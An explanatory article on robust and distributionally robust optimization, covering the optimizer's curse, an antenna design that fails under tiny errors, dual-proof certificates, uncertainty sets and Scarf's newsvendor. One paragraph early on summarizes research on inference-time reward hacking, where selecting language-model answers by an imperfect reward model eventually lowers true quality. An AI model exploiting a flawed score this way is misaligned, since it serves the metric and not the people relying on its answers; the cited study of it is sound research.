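# Robust and distributionally robust optimization: what worst-case certificates guarantee when the model may be wrong

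## Why can the best choice in a model disappoint in reality?

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics for decisions whose results depend on uncertain numbers. The analyst specifies a set of scenarios for those numbers and looks for a decision that performs acceptably in all of them, whereas ordinary optimization uses a single best guess. Distributionally robust optimization requires the decision to perform acceptably under every probability distribution in a specified set. In *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, Nemirovski (2012) traces the robust approach to a 1973 paper by Soyster, which researchers ignored until interest revived around 1997.

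Both approaches use the vocabulary of ordinary optimization, which a small invented example can introduce. A farmer wants to mix 100 kilograms of feed from maize and soy meal. The decision is how many kilograms of each to use. The objective is the quantity to minimize or maximize, here the cost. A constraint is a condition the decision must meet, here that the mix contain at least 18 kilograms of protein. The parameters, or data, are the numbers the farmer looks up and cannot choose. Here they are the two prices and the protein contents, say 9 percent for maize and 45 percent for soy meal. If maize is cheaper, the best mix is 75 kilograms of maize and 25 of soy meal, which contains exactly 18 kilograms of protein.

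The looked-up numbers make up the nominal model, the single set of data (or single distribution, when the data are random) assumed to be true in ordinary optimization. The 75/25 mix is the nominal solution, the decision that is optimal if the nominal model is exactly right. More soy meal would add cost without any benefit in the nominal model, so the optimal mix only just meets the protein requirement. If the maize turns out to contain 8.5 percent protein, the feed falls short.

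### Four sources of the gap

A decision can turn out worse than it looked in the model because of the solver, limited data, a wrong model, or a wrong objective. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them, even though a real failure often has several.

The solver, the program that does the calculation, stops at an approximate answer. For a linear problem like the feed mix, where the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the decision variables, that answer is usually more accurate than anyone needs. On harder problems, a solver may stop well short of the optimum. More computing reduces this source of error but no other, so calculating the recipe to more decimal places doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the maize.

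Limited data produce chance errors. A protein figure averaged over ten samples will be somewhat off, and one averaged over a thousand would be closer. Such errors become harmful once someone optimizes over them, even though they are as often too high as too low.

More data of the same kind may not repair a wrong model. Nemirovski lists sources of data error other than sample size: forecasts of things that do not exist yet, such as future demand, measurements of quantities that drift around their nominal values, and decisions that nobody can carry out exactly as computed. The model's structure can also be wrong. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a case in which even infinite data do not help. Suppose a treatment's dose runs from 0 to 1, and its benefit rises linearly to a peak, then falls linearly to zero at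 dose 1. An analyst with unlimited observations, spread evenly over all doses, fits a single straight line through the origin. If the peak is at dose 0.99, their formulas give a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 6 percent of the peak benefit, which most people would accept as a good fit. But the fitted line never turns down, so the best dose in the model is 1, with a predicted benefit of 99.5 percent of the peak. The true benefit at that dose is zero.

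Finally, the objective may measure the wrong thing. Developers of language models regularly face this problem when they score answers with a reward model, a program that estimates, for instance, which answer a user would prefer. A simple way to use the score is to generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of such selection methods, true quality inevitably rises at first and then declines as the selection grows stronger. The paper proposes hedging, which means relying less heavily on a score known to be imperfect.

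### The optimizer's curse

The trouble with chance errors, called the optimizer's curse, is subtler than the other three. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a person who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their example and adds a short proof.

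Suppose three options are each worth zero, but an analyst doesn't know this and estimates the value of each. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of one. They are unbiased, so if someone chose the second option before seeing any estimates, its estimated value would match its true value on average over many repetitions.

Now suppose the analyst sees the estimates before choosing, and they are −0.7, 0.2 and 1.1. The analyst picks the third option, expects 1.1 and gets zero. A different option might rank highest with new estimates, but its estimate would probably still be positive, because the highest of the three is negative only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. Over many repetitions, the highest estimate averages 0.85 while the chosen option is always worth zero, so the average disappointment is 85 percent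 of the standard deviation of the estimates.

An estimate is a true value plus an error. An option can rank first because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and the ranking doesn't show which. In this example the true values are all equal, so the option with the largest positive error ranks first. More options mean more chances of a large error, so the average disappointment rises from 0.56 with two options to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

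Ben-Haim's proof does not assume that the errors are normal or independent. The pick is the option with the highest estimate, and the champion is the option with the highest true value. The disappointment is the pick's estimate minus its true value. The champion's estimate is no higher than the pick's, and its true value is no lower, so the disappointment is at least the champion's estimate minus the champion's true value. Which option is the champion does not depend on the estimates, so this second difference averages zero, and the disappointment must average zero or more.

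The size of the disappointment depends on the case, and it is near its largest when the options have equal true values. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are −3, 0 and 3, it falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. If every plan for developing an oil field uses the same mistaken estimate of how much oil it holds, the plans all look too good or all look too bad, so the error has less effect on which plan ranks first.

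A disappointing result doesn't make the choice a bad one. In the example with three options worth zero, no other option would have done better. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, points out that the error is in the value the analyst reports for the choice, which is too optimistic. The same effect is called the winner's curse in auctions and tenders, where the contractor with the lowest bid is likely to have underestimated the costs.

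Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior distribution for how much options of this kind tend to be worth. Bayes' rule then pulls each estimate towards the prior average, more strongly the noisier the estimate is. If the prior and the estimation error are both normal and equally wide, an estimate that lies 1.1 above the prior average shrinks to 0.55 above it. If the analyst chooses the option with the highest revised value, the expected disappointment is zero, provided that the distributions are right. Ben-Haim questions where an analyst would get these distributions and proposes a method that doesn't use probabilities. The analyst sets the least acceptable result, then prefers the option whose estimate can be off by the most, relative to its error scale, before the result drops below that level. Suppose the least acceptable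 result is 6. An option estimated at 10 with an error scale of 2 can be off by twice its scale. An option estimated at 8 with an error scale of 0.5 can be off by four times its scale, so Ben-Haim would choose it despite its lower estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the method that best corrects the estimate for a chosen option need not be the one that best helps to choose an option.

The curse is minor with three options, but it becomes serious when the decision consists of thousands of small assignments. Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that matches refugees to cities to raise employment. They modelled their artificial data closely on a published study, but constructed the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. They then followed the usual procedure of estimating a model, optimizing the assignment in it, and estimating the improvement with a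 model of the same kind. The estimated gains were around 60 percent, while published studies of refugee matching had reported 22 to 75 percent. A gain of this size, calculated in this way, is therefore weak evidence that real matching programmes work. They may still work, and Bastani and colleagues mention promising preliminary results from one research team that has begun to evaluate its programme without such a model. Evaluating decisions with a model is common. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimized a decision on an estimated model and reported an improvement, 53 evaluated it with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the decision.

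### An antenna that works only on paper

When Smith and Winkler's three options are all worth zero, the one the analyst picks is no worse than the others, but its estimated value is too high. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes a worse case, in which the nominal solution is useless and much better decisions are available.

The problem is to design an antenna. An antenna sends or receives more strongly in some directions than in others. A plot of its strength against direction shows a large bulge, the main lobe, where the engineer wants it, and smaller bulges, the sidelobes, elsewhere. A transmitter wastes energy through its sidelobes, and a receiver picks up interference through them. Engineers can build an antenna from many elements and give each one a weight that sets how strongly it contributes. The antenna's diagram, a function whose squared magnitude gives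 the strength in each direction, is then the weighted sum of the elements' diagrams.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski take 40 concentric rings lying flat, with radii from a tenth of a wavelength to four wavelengths. They choose the 40 weights to minimize the sidelobe level, defined as the largest absolute value of the diagram between 0 and 70 degrees above the plane. The diagram must stay between 0.9 and 1 in all directions from 77 to 90 degrees, a cone around the vertical. On a finite grid of angles, this is a small linear problem that a solver handles easily. The nominal solution has a sidelobe level of 0.018, less than 2 percent of the main beam. Energy scales with the square, so this is about 0.03 percent in energy.

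The weights in a real antenna are settings of physical devices, which can't hold them exactly. To simulate these errors, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski multiplied each weight by its own random factor between 0.999 and 1.001, and repeated this for 100 simulated antennas. The sidelobe level was now between 97 and 536. The main beam, which should have stayed between 0.9 and 1, missed that range by as much as 1,338.

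Errors of a tenth of a percent can do this because the nominal design adds up very large contributions of opposite sign, which cancel almost perfectly and leave a total below 1. The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the weights involved. The diagram of a single ring never exceeds π in size, so errors of 0.1 percent can shift the total by at most 0.001 times π times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. For a shift of 536, that sum has to be at least 170,000, or more than 4,000 per ring on average. The nominal model doesn't penalize reliance on this cancellation, because it contains no errors that could disturb it. The design failed because its quality depended on a precision that no workshop can achieve, not because of an inaccurate solver or any doubt about the formula for the rings.

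The two robust designs in the study allow for such errors from the start. The interval design guards against every combination of errors up to 0.1 percent, including the one in which all 40 do the greatest harm at once. The ellipsoidal design leaves a safety margin proportional to the typical combined effect of independent random errors, which rarely all do the greatest harm together. The table gives the sidelobe levels. For cases with errors, it shows the lowest and highest levels among the 100 simulated antennas.

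| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal robust | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Interval robust | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The ellipsoidal design is more than three times worse than the nominal one on paper, but over a thousand times better in the simulations. It also considerably outperforms the interval design, though Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that its type of safety margin is justified only where there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that large ones are very rare. They chose the antenna, a simplified example, to make a point, so its numbers don't show how badly a typical nominal solution performs. Nominal solutions also failed in 13 of 90 standard test problems, where random errors of 0.01 percent led them to violate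 some constraint by more than half of its required value.

### The claim a certificate makes

A worst-case certificate guarantees that the result of a given decision is at least as good as a stated bound for all parameter values in a specified set, called the uncertainty set. In the distributionally robust version, an ambiguity set of probability distributions replaces the uncertainty set, and the bound applies to the expected result, or another average-like measure, under each distribution. For the interval design, the certificate guarantees that if none of the 40 errors exceeds 0.1 percent, the main beam stays within its band and the sidelobe level does not exceed the calculated value at any angle on the grid.

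The certificate is stronger than a test because it covers every combination of errors up to the stated size, while the simulations covered only 100. Unlike a forecast, it gives no probability that the errors will stay that small, and it guarantees nothing if they are larger. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006) therefore proposed, in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, a version that also limits how fast performance can deteriorate as errors grow beyond that size. Both robust antennas still performed well in simulation when the errors were 20 times larger than planned, but a certificate for errors of 0.1 percent did not guarantee this.

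## What does a worst-case certificate state, and how is it checked?

A linear optimization problem has a list of decisions x, a cost c·x to minimize, and constraints Ax ≤ b. In the farmer's feed mix, x held the two quantities, c the two prices, and A and b the protein contents and the protein requirement (with reversed signs, because protein had a minimum). In robust optimization, the data (c, A, b) can be any member of the uncertainty set U, and the analyst solves the robust counterpart:

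minimize t, subject to c·x ≤ t and Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) in U.

The extra variable t is an upper bound on the cost. The solution comes with a certificate that the decision x meets every constraint and costs at most t as long as the data lie in U. Because t turns the uncertain cost into one more constraint, the analyst needs only a method for handling uncertain constraints. The analyst can also treat the constraints one at a time, since x has to satisfy each of them for all the data in U.

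Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski list three assumptions behind this definition in their textbook. The decision maker fixes all of x before learning the true data. The decision maker is responsible for the consequences only if the data lie in U. The constraints are hard, meaning that even a small violation is unacceptable when the data lie in U. A chemical plant has hard constraints, because one stage of production cannot use more of a substance than the previous stage produced.

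### Three numbers that prove a bound

A small invented example shows what a certificate looks like. A workshop has 100 machine-hours a week and makes two products. A unit of the first takes 2 hours and a unit of the second takes 1 hour, but these times may rise by up to 0.4 and 0.3 hours respectively. The manager doesn't expect both to reach their maximum together, so the uncertainty set also requires the two rises, as fractions of their maxima, to sum to at most 1. For example, one product's time can rise by its maximum if the other's doesn't rise, or both can rise by half their maxima.

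The plan is to make 30 units of the first product and 20 of the second. The nominal load is 2 × 30 + 1 × 20 = 80 hours. If ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the two fractions, the extra load is 12ζ₁ + 6ζ₂ hours, because 0.4 × 30 = 12 and 0.3 × 20 = 6. The worst case is a full delay of the first product, which adds 12 hours. The load therefore never exceeds 92 hours, and the plan fits.

With two products, anyone can see which case is the worst. With hundreds of them, a reader would have to trust the program that searched for it, unless the program also supplies a dual proof, a short list of numbers that anyone can check by arithmetic. Here, the numbers z = 6, p₁ = 6 and p₂ = 0 are enough. None of them is negative, z + p₁ is at least 12, and z + p₂ is at least 6. For all permitted fractions it follows that

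12ζ₁ + 6ζ₂ ≤ (z + p₁)ζ₁ + (z + p₂)ζ₂ = z(ζ₁ + ζ₂) + p₁ζ₁ + p₂ζ₂ ≤ z + p₁ + p₂ = 12.

The first inequality holds because the numbers passed the checks and the fractions are not negative. The last holds because the fractions sum to at most 1 and neither exceeds 1. This argument covers infinitely many combinations of delays.

Any numbers that pass the checks prove a bound, wherever they came from. For example, z = 10, p₁ = 5 and p₂ = 0 also pass. They prove only that the extra load is at most 15 hours, but that is enough to show that the plan fits. The values z = 5, p₁ = 5 and p₂ = 0 fail because 10 is less than 12, so they prove nothing. A faulty solver can therefore produce numbers that fail the checks, but a correct check will never accept a false bound.

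Showing that a plan does not fit is simpler, because one scenario in which it exceeds the available hours is enough. Suppose the manager wants to make 35 and 25 units, for a nominal load of 95 hours. If the first product suffers half its maximum delay, it takes 2.2 hours per unit, and the load is 77 + 25 = 102 hours, so the plan does not fit throughout the set. The worst scenario would bring the load to 109 hours, but the manager doesn't need to find it.

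Testing many scenarios without finding a failure neither proves nor refutes the claim. If the manager tried a thousand random delays on the original plan, all of them would pass, but the test would not rule out a failure among the delays left out. Sets with corners are an exception. The load is linear in the delays, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set, and testing this set's three corners, with loads of 80, 92 and 86 hours, proves the bound. But if 40 coefficients can each vary independently between two extremes, there are more than a trillion corners. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998), one of the papers that revived the field, rejects lists of scenarios because even simple sets would need unrealistically many.

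Random tests can also miss a large problem. In PILOT4, a standard test problem for linear solvers, the nominal solution meets one constraint with nothing to spare. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski calculate that if the coefficients are off by up to 0.1 percent, the worst violation is about 450 percent of the required value. But about half of 1,000 random perturbations caused no violation, because a random error is as likely to help as to hurt.

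### From infinitely many constraints to a few

The three numbers in the workshop example come from duality, a general relationship between maximization and minimization problems. For a fixed plan x, any linear constraint with uncertain data can be written as

e₁(x)ζ₁ + … + e_L(x)ζ_L ≤ s(x) for every ζ in the set.

Here ζ₁ to ζ_L are the uncertain factors, e₁(x) to e_L(x) are the extra loads the plan incurs per unit of each factor, and s(x) is the room left in the nominal case. In the workshop, the extra loads were 12 and 6, and the room was 20. The constraint holds throughout the set if the maximum of the left-hand side is at most s(x).

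Suppose a list of linear inequalities describes the set. Multiplying each inequality by a non-negative weight and adding the results gives a new inequality. If its left-hand side is the same as the constraint's, its right-hand side is an upper bound on the extra load. By the duality theorem of linear optimization, the best choice of weights gives exactly the maximum extra load, provided that the maximum is finite, so every true bound can be proved this way.

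The statement "the constraint holds for every ζ" is thus equivalent to "suitable weights exist", and a solver can handle the second statement. The extra loads and the remaining room depend linearly on x, so the solver can even look for the plan and its proof at the same time. For the workshop, it would choose non-negative values of x₁, x₂, z, p₁ and p₂ that satisfy

2x₁ + x₂ + z + p₁ + p₂ ≤ 100, z + p₁ ≥ 0.4x₁, and z + p₂ ≥ 0.3x₂.

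These three inequalities replace infinitely many constraints, one for each combination of delays. The values of z, p₁ and p₂ that the solver returns with any plan are the dual proof.

The argument extends to sets with curved boundaries, although the weights then obey different rules, and the description of the set must have some point that satisfies it with room to spare. The shape of the set determines what kind of problem the solver faces:

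| Uncertainty set of a linear problem | Robust counterpart |
|---|---|
| Polyhedral: described by linear inequalities | Linear problem |
| Ellipsoidal: one ellipsoid or an intersection of several | Conic quadratic problem |
| Semidefinite: described by linear matrix inequalities | Semidefinite problem |

In a conic quadratic problem, a constraint may require the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to stay below a linear expression. In a semidefinite problem, a constraint may require that a symmetric matrix, whose entries depend linearly on the variables, has no negative eigenvalue. Efficient algorithms exist for all three kinds of problem, and the size of the robust counterpart grows only polynomially with the size of the set's description.

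Ben-Tal and Nemirovski generalize these cases in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*. They argue that a linear problem has a tractable robust counterpart for practically any convex set whose membership a program can check efficiently. Given a proposed plan, a program calculates the worst scenario for each constraint. If the plan fails in one of these scenarios, the program adds the constraint for that scenario, which rules out every plan that would fail there, including this one. If the plan survives the worst scenario for every constraint, it is robust. Unlike ordinary testing, this method requires finding the worst scenario exactly, which the program can do for a linear constraint and a convex set.

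### Box, ellipsoid and budget

How much room a plan must leave for errors depends on the choice of uncertainty set. Let dⱼ be the largest extra load that coefficient j alone can cause under the chosen plan. In the workshop, these loads are 12 and 6 hours. The three common sets combine these loads differently.

In 1973, Soyster let every column of the coefficient matrix vary in its own set. When the decisions can't be negative, the robust counterpart is the ordinary linear problem with every coefficient at its worst value. If each coefficient has its own interval, the set is a box and the safety margin is the sum of all the dⱼ. For the workshop, the margin is 18 hours and the guaranteed load is 98. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe this model as extremely conservative, because the coefficients of a constraint will rarely all be at their worst together.

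An ellipsoid excludes such combinations. Its margin is Ω times the square root of the sum of the squares of the dⱼ, where Ω sets the size of the ellipsoid. With Ω = 1, the workshop's margin is √(144 + 36), or 13.4 hours. The ellipsoidal antenna design used this kind of margin, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compare to engineers' habit of allowing for three standard deviations.

In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) limit how many coefficients can be at their worst at once, using a budget Γ between 0 and n, the number of uncertain coefficients in the constraint. The margin is the sum of the Γ largest dⱼ, and if Γ is not a whole number, the next largest counts in part. A budget of 0 gives the nominal problem, and a budget of n gives Soyster's box. The workshop has a budget of 1. The general dual proof has the same form as the one above, except that the total becomes Γz plus the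 sum of the pⱼ. This robust counterpart is still a linear problem, which helps when decisions must be whole numbers, such as how many machines to buy, because conic quadratic constraints make such problems harder to solve.

To compare the sets fairly, suppose a constraint has 100 uncertain coefficients, which may now be too low as well as too high, and the analyst wants at most a 1 percent chance of violating it. Under assumptions explained below, Ω = 3.03 or Γ = 30.3 is enough. The margins then depend on how the plan spreads its load, since a coefficient causes no extra load if the plan doesn't use its product.

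| Set | 100 coefficients add up to 1 each | 30 add up to 1 each, 70 add nothing | 1 adds up to 10, 99 add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Ellipsoid | 30.3 | 16.6 | 30.3 |
| Budget | 30.3 | 30 | 10 |
| Ellipsoid cut off by the box | 30.3 | 16.6 | 10 |

Neither the ellipsoid nor the budget always gives the smaller margin. In the second case, the budget margin is as large as the box margin, because 30 coefficients can all be at their worst within a budget of 30.3. In the third, the ellipsoid margin is three times the largest change the single active coefficient can cause, because the ellipsoid extends beyond the box. Intersecting the ellipsoid with the box removes this excess. The probability bound remains valid, and the robust counterpart is still a conic quadratic problem.

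### What the probability bounds assume

If the errors are random and can fall outside the set, the probability that a plan violates a given constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2) for an ellipsoid and at most exp(−Γ²/2n) for a budget set.

To derive the bound for the ellipsoid, write the extra load as X = d₁η₁ + … + dₙηₙ, where the random errors ηⱼ lie between −1 and 1 and average zero. Let D be the square root of the sum of the squares of the dⱼ, so that the margin is ΩD. A violation requires X to exceed this margin. For any positive number θ, Markov's inequality implies that

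P(X ≥ ΩD) ≤ E[exp(θX)] / exp(θΩD).

If the errors are independent, the expectation on the right is a product with one factor per error. Because each error averages zero and stays between −1 and 1, its factor is at most exp(θ²dⱼ²/2). Multiplying the factors gives an upper bound of exp(θ²D²/2 − θΩD). This bound is smallest at θ = Ω/D, where it equals exp(−Ω²/2).

The budget bound takes one more step than the ellipsoid bound. Assuming for simplicity that Γ is a whole number, the margin is the sum of the Γ largest loads, and d* is the smallest of these loads. If the constraint fails, the errors outside this group must contribute more than the amount by which the errors inside it fall short of their maximum contribution. Dividing by d* shows that a weighted sum of the errors must then exceed Γ, with all weights between 0 and 1. The argument used for the ellipsoid now gives the bound exp(nθ²/2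 − θΓ), which becomes exp(−Γ²/2n) when θ = Γ/n. This bound does not depend on the plan, so the analyst can choose Γ before the plan is known.

Bertsimas and Sim assume that the errors are symmetric as well as independent and bounded, which lets them prove a sharper bound that is the best possible under these assumptions. To keep the risk below 1 percent with 200 uncertain coefficients, the simple bound requires a budget of 42.9 and the sharper bound requires 33.9. With 2,000 coefficients, the sharper bound requires a budget of 105, about 5 percent of the total. With five coefficients, the constraint needs full protection because there are too few errors to cancel reliably.

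The ellipsoid bound does not require the errors to be symmetric, as long as they average zero. The errors can also be unbounded, as in the normal distribution, but they must have light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. Otherwise the expectation of exp(θX) can be infinite, and the first step of the derivation fails.

The most important assumption is that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that all 100 errors in the first column of the table have a common cause, which sets all the coefficients to their highest possible values or all to their lowest, with equal probability. The extra load is then either 100 or −100, so it exceeds the margin of 30.3 half the time, although the formula gives a risk of at most 1 percent.

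When the assumptions do hold, a plan can satisfy its constraint far more often than the data fall inside its set. If 100 independent errors are each always at one of their two extremes, −1 or 1, their squares sum to 100, while the ellipsoid with Ω = 3.03 only contains errors whose squares sum to at most 9.2. The data never lie inside the set, yet the constraint still holds at least 99 percent of the time. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet point out that the ellipsoid's bound on the probability of violating the constraint doesn't depend on the number of uncertain parameters, whereas the probability that the data fall outside the set usually does. Such an ellipsoid is therefore not necessarily a region where the data will probably be.

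Both bounds apply to one constraint at a time. A plan with 500 constraints could have up to 500 times the risk of failing somewhere. However, under these assumptions, reducing the bound from one in a hundred to one in a million raises Ω from 3.03 to 5.26, which increases the margin by only 73 percent.

Even when an analyst only needs a constraint to hold with 99 percent probability, imposing that condition directly is often difficult. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski explain in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* that it is usually hard even to check whether a given plan meets such a condition, especially when the permitted risk is tiny. The plans that meet it also often form a non-convex region, which is hard to search. A robust constraint is stricter than necessary, but a solver can handle it.

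### When the exact worst case is out of reach

So far the constraints have been linear, which makes the worst scenario easy to find. In a box, for example, each error takes whichever extreme adds to the load, regardless of the others. This no longer works if the constraint contains squares or absolute values of sums, because the most harmful value of one error depends on the rest. The worst case is still at a corner of the box, but there may be no better general method than searching an enormous number of corners.

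Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example in which the sum of absolute deviations from several targets may not exceed 1. Each target is a weighted sum of the same uncertain factors, which vary in a box. Even checking one given plan is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases would also solve many famous problems that have no known efficient solution. They show that the check amounts to maximizing a quadratic function over a box, and that even getting within 4 percent of the maximum is NP-hard.

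Whether an exact robust counterpart is tractable depends on the constraint as well as the uncertainty set. For convex quadratic constraints, the counterpart is a semidefinite problem when the set is a single ellipsoid, but it is NP-hard in general when the set is a box or another intersection of ellipsoids. For semidefinite constraints, it is NP-hard in general even when the set is a single ellipsoid. When a short list of scenarios describes the set, the counterpart is tractable for both kinds of constraint, because it only repeats the original constraint once for each scenario.

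When the exact problem is too hard, analysts use a safe approximation, a stricter condition that a solver can handle. Every plan that satisfies it also satisfies the original constraint throughout the uncertainty set. Suppose two errors can move a drill off its target, one by up to 3 millimetres east or west and the other by up to 4 millimetres north or south. By Pythagoras' theorem, the drill can be at most 5 millimetres off. An analyst who couldn't calculate this could add the two errors to get a valid but looser bound of 7 millimetres. With that bound, the analyst can certify the drill for a tolerance of 8 millimetres but not for 6, although the drill would stay within both.

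A failed approximation is therefore not a refutation. For that, someone still has to find a scenario in which the plan fails.

The tightness factor measures how much an approximation can overstate the possible error. If the factor is 1.4, any plan the approximation rejects would fail if all possible errors were 1.4 times larger. The drill has this factor, 7 divided by 5. Adding up the errors becomes a poor method when there are many of them. For example, with 100 equal errors in perpendicular directions, the factor is 10.

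Better approximations exist. For convex quadratic constraints with box uncertainty, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski present a semidefinite approximation whose factor is at most π/2, about 1.57, however many uncertain numbers there are. If an analyst wants protection against errors of 10 percent and the approximation rejects a plan, then some combination of errors of at most 15.7 percent breaks that plan. For general intersections of ellipsoids, the guaranteed factor grows with the complexity of the set, but so slowly that it stays below 6.1 even for extremely large descriptions. For semidefinite constraints with box uncertainty, the factor is again π/2 if each uncertain number changes the matrix by a term of rank at most 2.

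Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider a moderate factor acceptable because analysts seldom know the size of the errors precisely. This argument is reasonable when the 10 percent was a rough guess, but less convincing when the limits are exact, such as tolerances that a manufacturer guarantees, because wrongly rejecting a plan may then be expensive.

### Decisions that can wait

All the certificates so far assume that the decision maker fixes everything in advance, but many real decisions are made in stages. Suppose a shop sells between 80 and 120 units a week, must never run out, and wants as little stock as possible left after two weeks. It places one order before each week. If it fixes both orders now, it needs to order 120 units each time, and 80 are left over if it sells only 80 each week. But the shop will know the first week's sales when it places the second order, so it can order 120 units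 at first and then reorder exactly what it sold. It still never runs out, and at most 40 units are left over.

The second order is an adjustable decision. In the adjustable robust counterpart, the analyst looks for a rule for choosing that order from the information available when it is placed, and the certificate covers the rule. Treating the second order as fixed would leave the certificate true but make it unnecessarily pessimistic, guaranteeing at most 80 leftover units instead of 40.

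Waiting does not always improve the guarantee. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that if each constraint has separate uncertain data and the possible decisions are bounded, the best robust result equals the worst result that a decision maker with full knowledge of the data could face. Knowing the data in advance would still help in favourable cases but would not raise the guaranteed minimum. The shop benefits from waiting because the first week's sales affect both its need for stock and its leftovers.

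A rule can be any function of the observed data, and it is generally unclear how to store such a function in a computer, let alone find the best one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that even some simple-looking adjustable problems are NP-hard. They therefore restrict the search to affine rules, in which each decision is a constant plus a weighted sum of the observed data. The shop's rule is affine, with a constant of 0 and a weight of 1 on the first week's sales. The solver then only has to choose the constants and weights. If the coefficients of the adjustable decisions are certain, as they are for the shop, the duality method works as before, and the problem is no harder in kind than an ordinary robust counterpart.

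Some variables should be adjustable even though nobody decides them. If the workshop's planner writes the constraint as "hours used plus idle hours equal 100" and treats idle hours as a fixed decision, no plan that produces anything is robust, because the hours used change with the delays while the idle hours stay fixed. The planner should write "hours used are at most 100", or let the idle hours depend on the delays. The same applies to stock levels, which follow from orders and sales.

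Affine rules can also fail where a simple non-affine rule works. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's paper on uncertain linear programs contains an example that can be retold as a feed mix. One kilogram of feed must contain at least one unit each of vitamins A and B. A kilogram of the first ingredient contains a units of A and 1 unit of B, and a kilogram of the second contains 1 unit of A and 2 − a units of B, where a lies between 0.5 and 1.5. No fixed mix works for every value of a. A farmer who can measure a before mixing can always meet both requirements by using only the first ingredient if a is at least 1 and only the second otherwise. Whenever a is below 1, even a little of the first ingredient leaves too little vitamin A, and whenever a is above 1, even a little of the second leaves too little vitamin B. The proportions therefore have to jump at a = 1, and no affine rule can do this because it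 changes them gradually.

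## What changes when the probabilities themselves are uncertain?

A robust counterpart treats every scenario in the uncertainty set alike, however rarely it occurs. That suits a constraint that must never fail. But a shop that orders stock weekly cares more about its average profit, which depends on how often each level of demand occurs. Stochastic optimization, the usual method for such problems, takes one probability distribution as its nominal model and looks for the decision with the lowest expected loss. However, someone has to estimate this distribution from past data or guess it, so it can be wrong too.

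In distributionally robust optimization, the analyst only has to name an ambiguity set 𝒫 of distributions that might be true. If h(x, ξ) is the loss from decision x when the uncertain data turn out to be ξ, the problem is

min over x of sup over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[h(x, ξ)].

E_Q is the expected value if Q is the true distribution. The supremum (sup) is the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest one. The value of this problem is the bound in the certificate.

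*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) explains that stochastic and robust optimization are the two extremes of this problem. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the supremum has no effect and the problem is the stochastic one. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on an uncertainty set, it includes those that put all the probability on one scenario. No average can be worse than the worst scenario, so the problem becomes the robust one.

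The newsvendor problem, a standard example in inventory theory, shows how much a robust decision can differ from one that trusts a single distribution. A shop buys units for 2 each before it knows the demand, sells them for 10, and throws away what is left. If it orders x units and the demand is d, its profit is 10 min(d, x) − 2x. Suppose the shop knows only that demand lies between 60 and 140. The worst case for any order is a demand of 60, so the robust order is 60 units, with a certain profit of 480. Suppose instead that the shop trusts a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. It should add units until the chance of selling the next one falls to 20 percent, where the expected revenue of 2 just covers the cost. That happens at about 117 units, and the expected profit is about 744.

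### Scarf's newsvendor

In 1958, Herbert Scarf solved the problem for a shop that knows the mean and standard deviation of demand but not the shape of its distribution. Researchers widely regard his paper as the first on distributionally robust optimization. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the best order as

x = μ + (σ/2) · (2η − 1)/√(η(1 − η)),

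where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and η is the profit per unit sold as a share of the price. (If η is very small, below 3.8 percent in this example, the best order is zero.) With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and η = 0.8, the order is 100 + 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 115. It exceeds the mean because a missed sale costs the shop 8 and a leftover unit only 2. If leftovers were the more expensive mistake, the order would fall below the mean, as *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) notes.

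To find out what this order guarantees, it helps to look at unmet demand, max(d − 115, 0). Sales are demand minus unmet demand, so the expected profit is 10 × 100 − 2 × 115 = 770, minus 10 times the expected unmet demand. The dual proof is the inequality

max(d − 115, 0) ≤ (d − 90)²/100 for every d.

The inequality holds for demand up to 115 because the left-hand side is zero and the right-hand side can't be negative. It holds above 115 because the right-hand side exceeds the left by (d − 140)²/100, which is never negative. The average of (d − 90)² is the variance plus the squared distance from the mean to 90, or 400 + 100 = 500. Dividing by 100 shows that unmet demand averages at most 5 units for every distribution with this mean and standard deviation, so the expected profit is at least 720.

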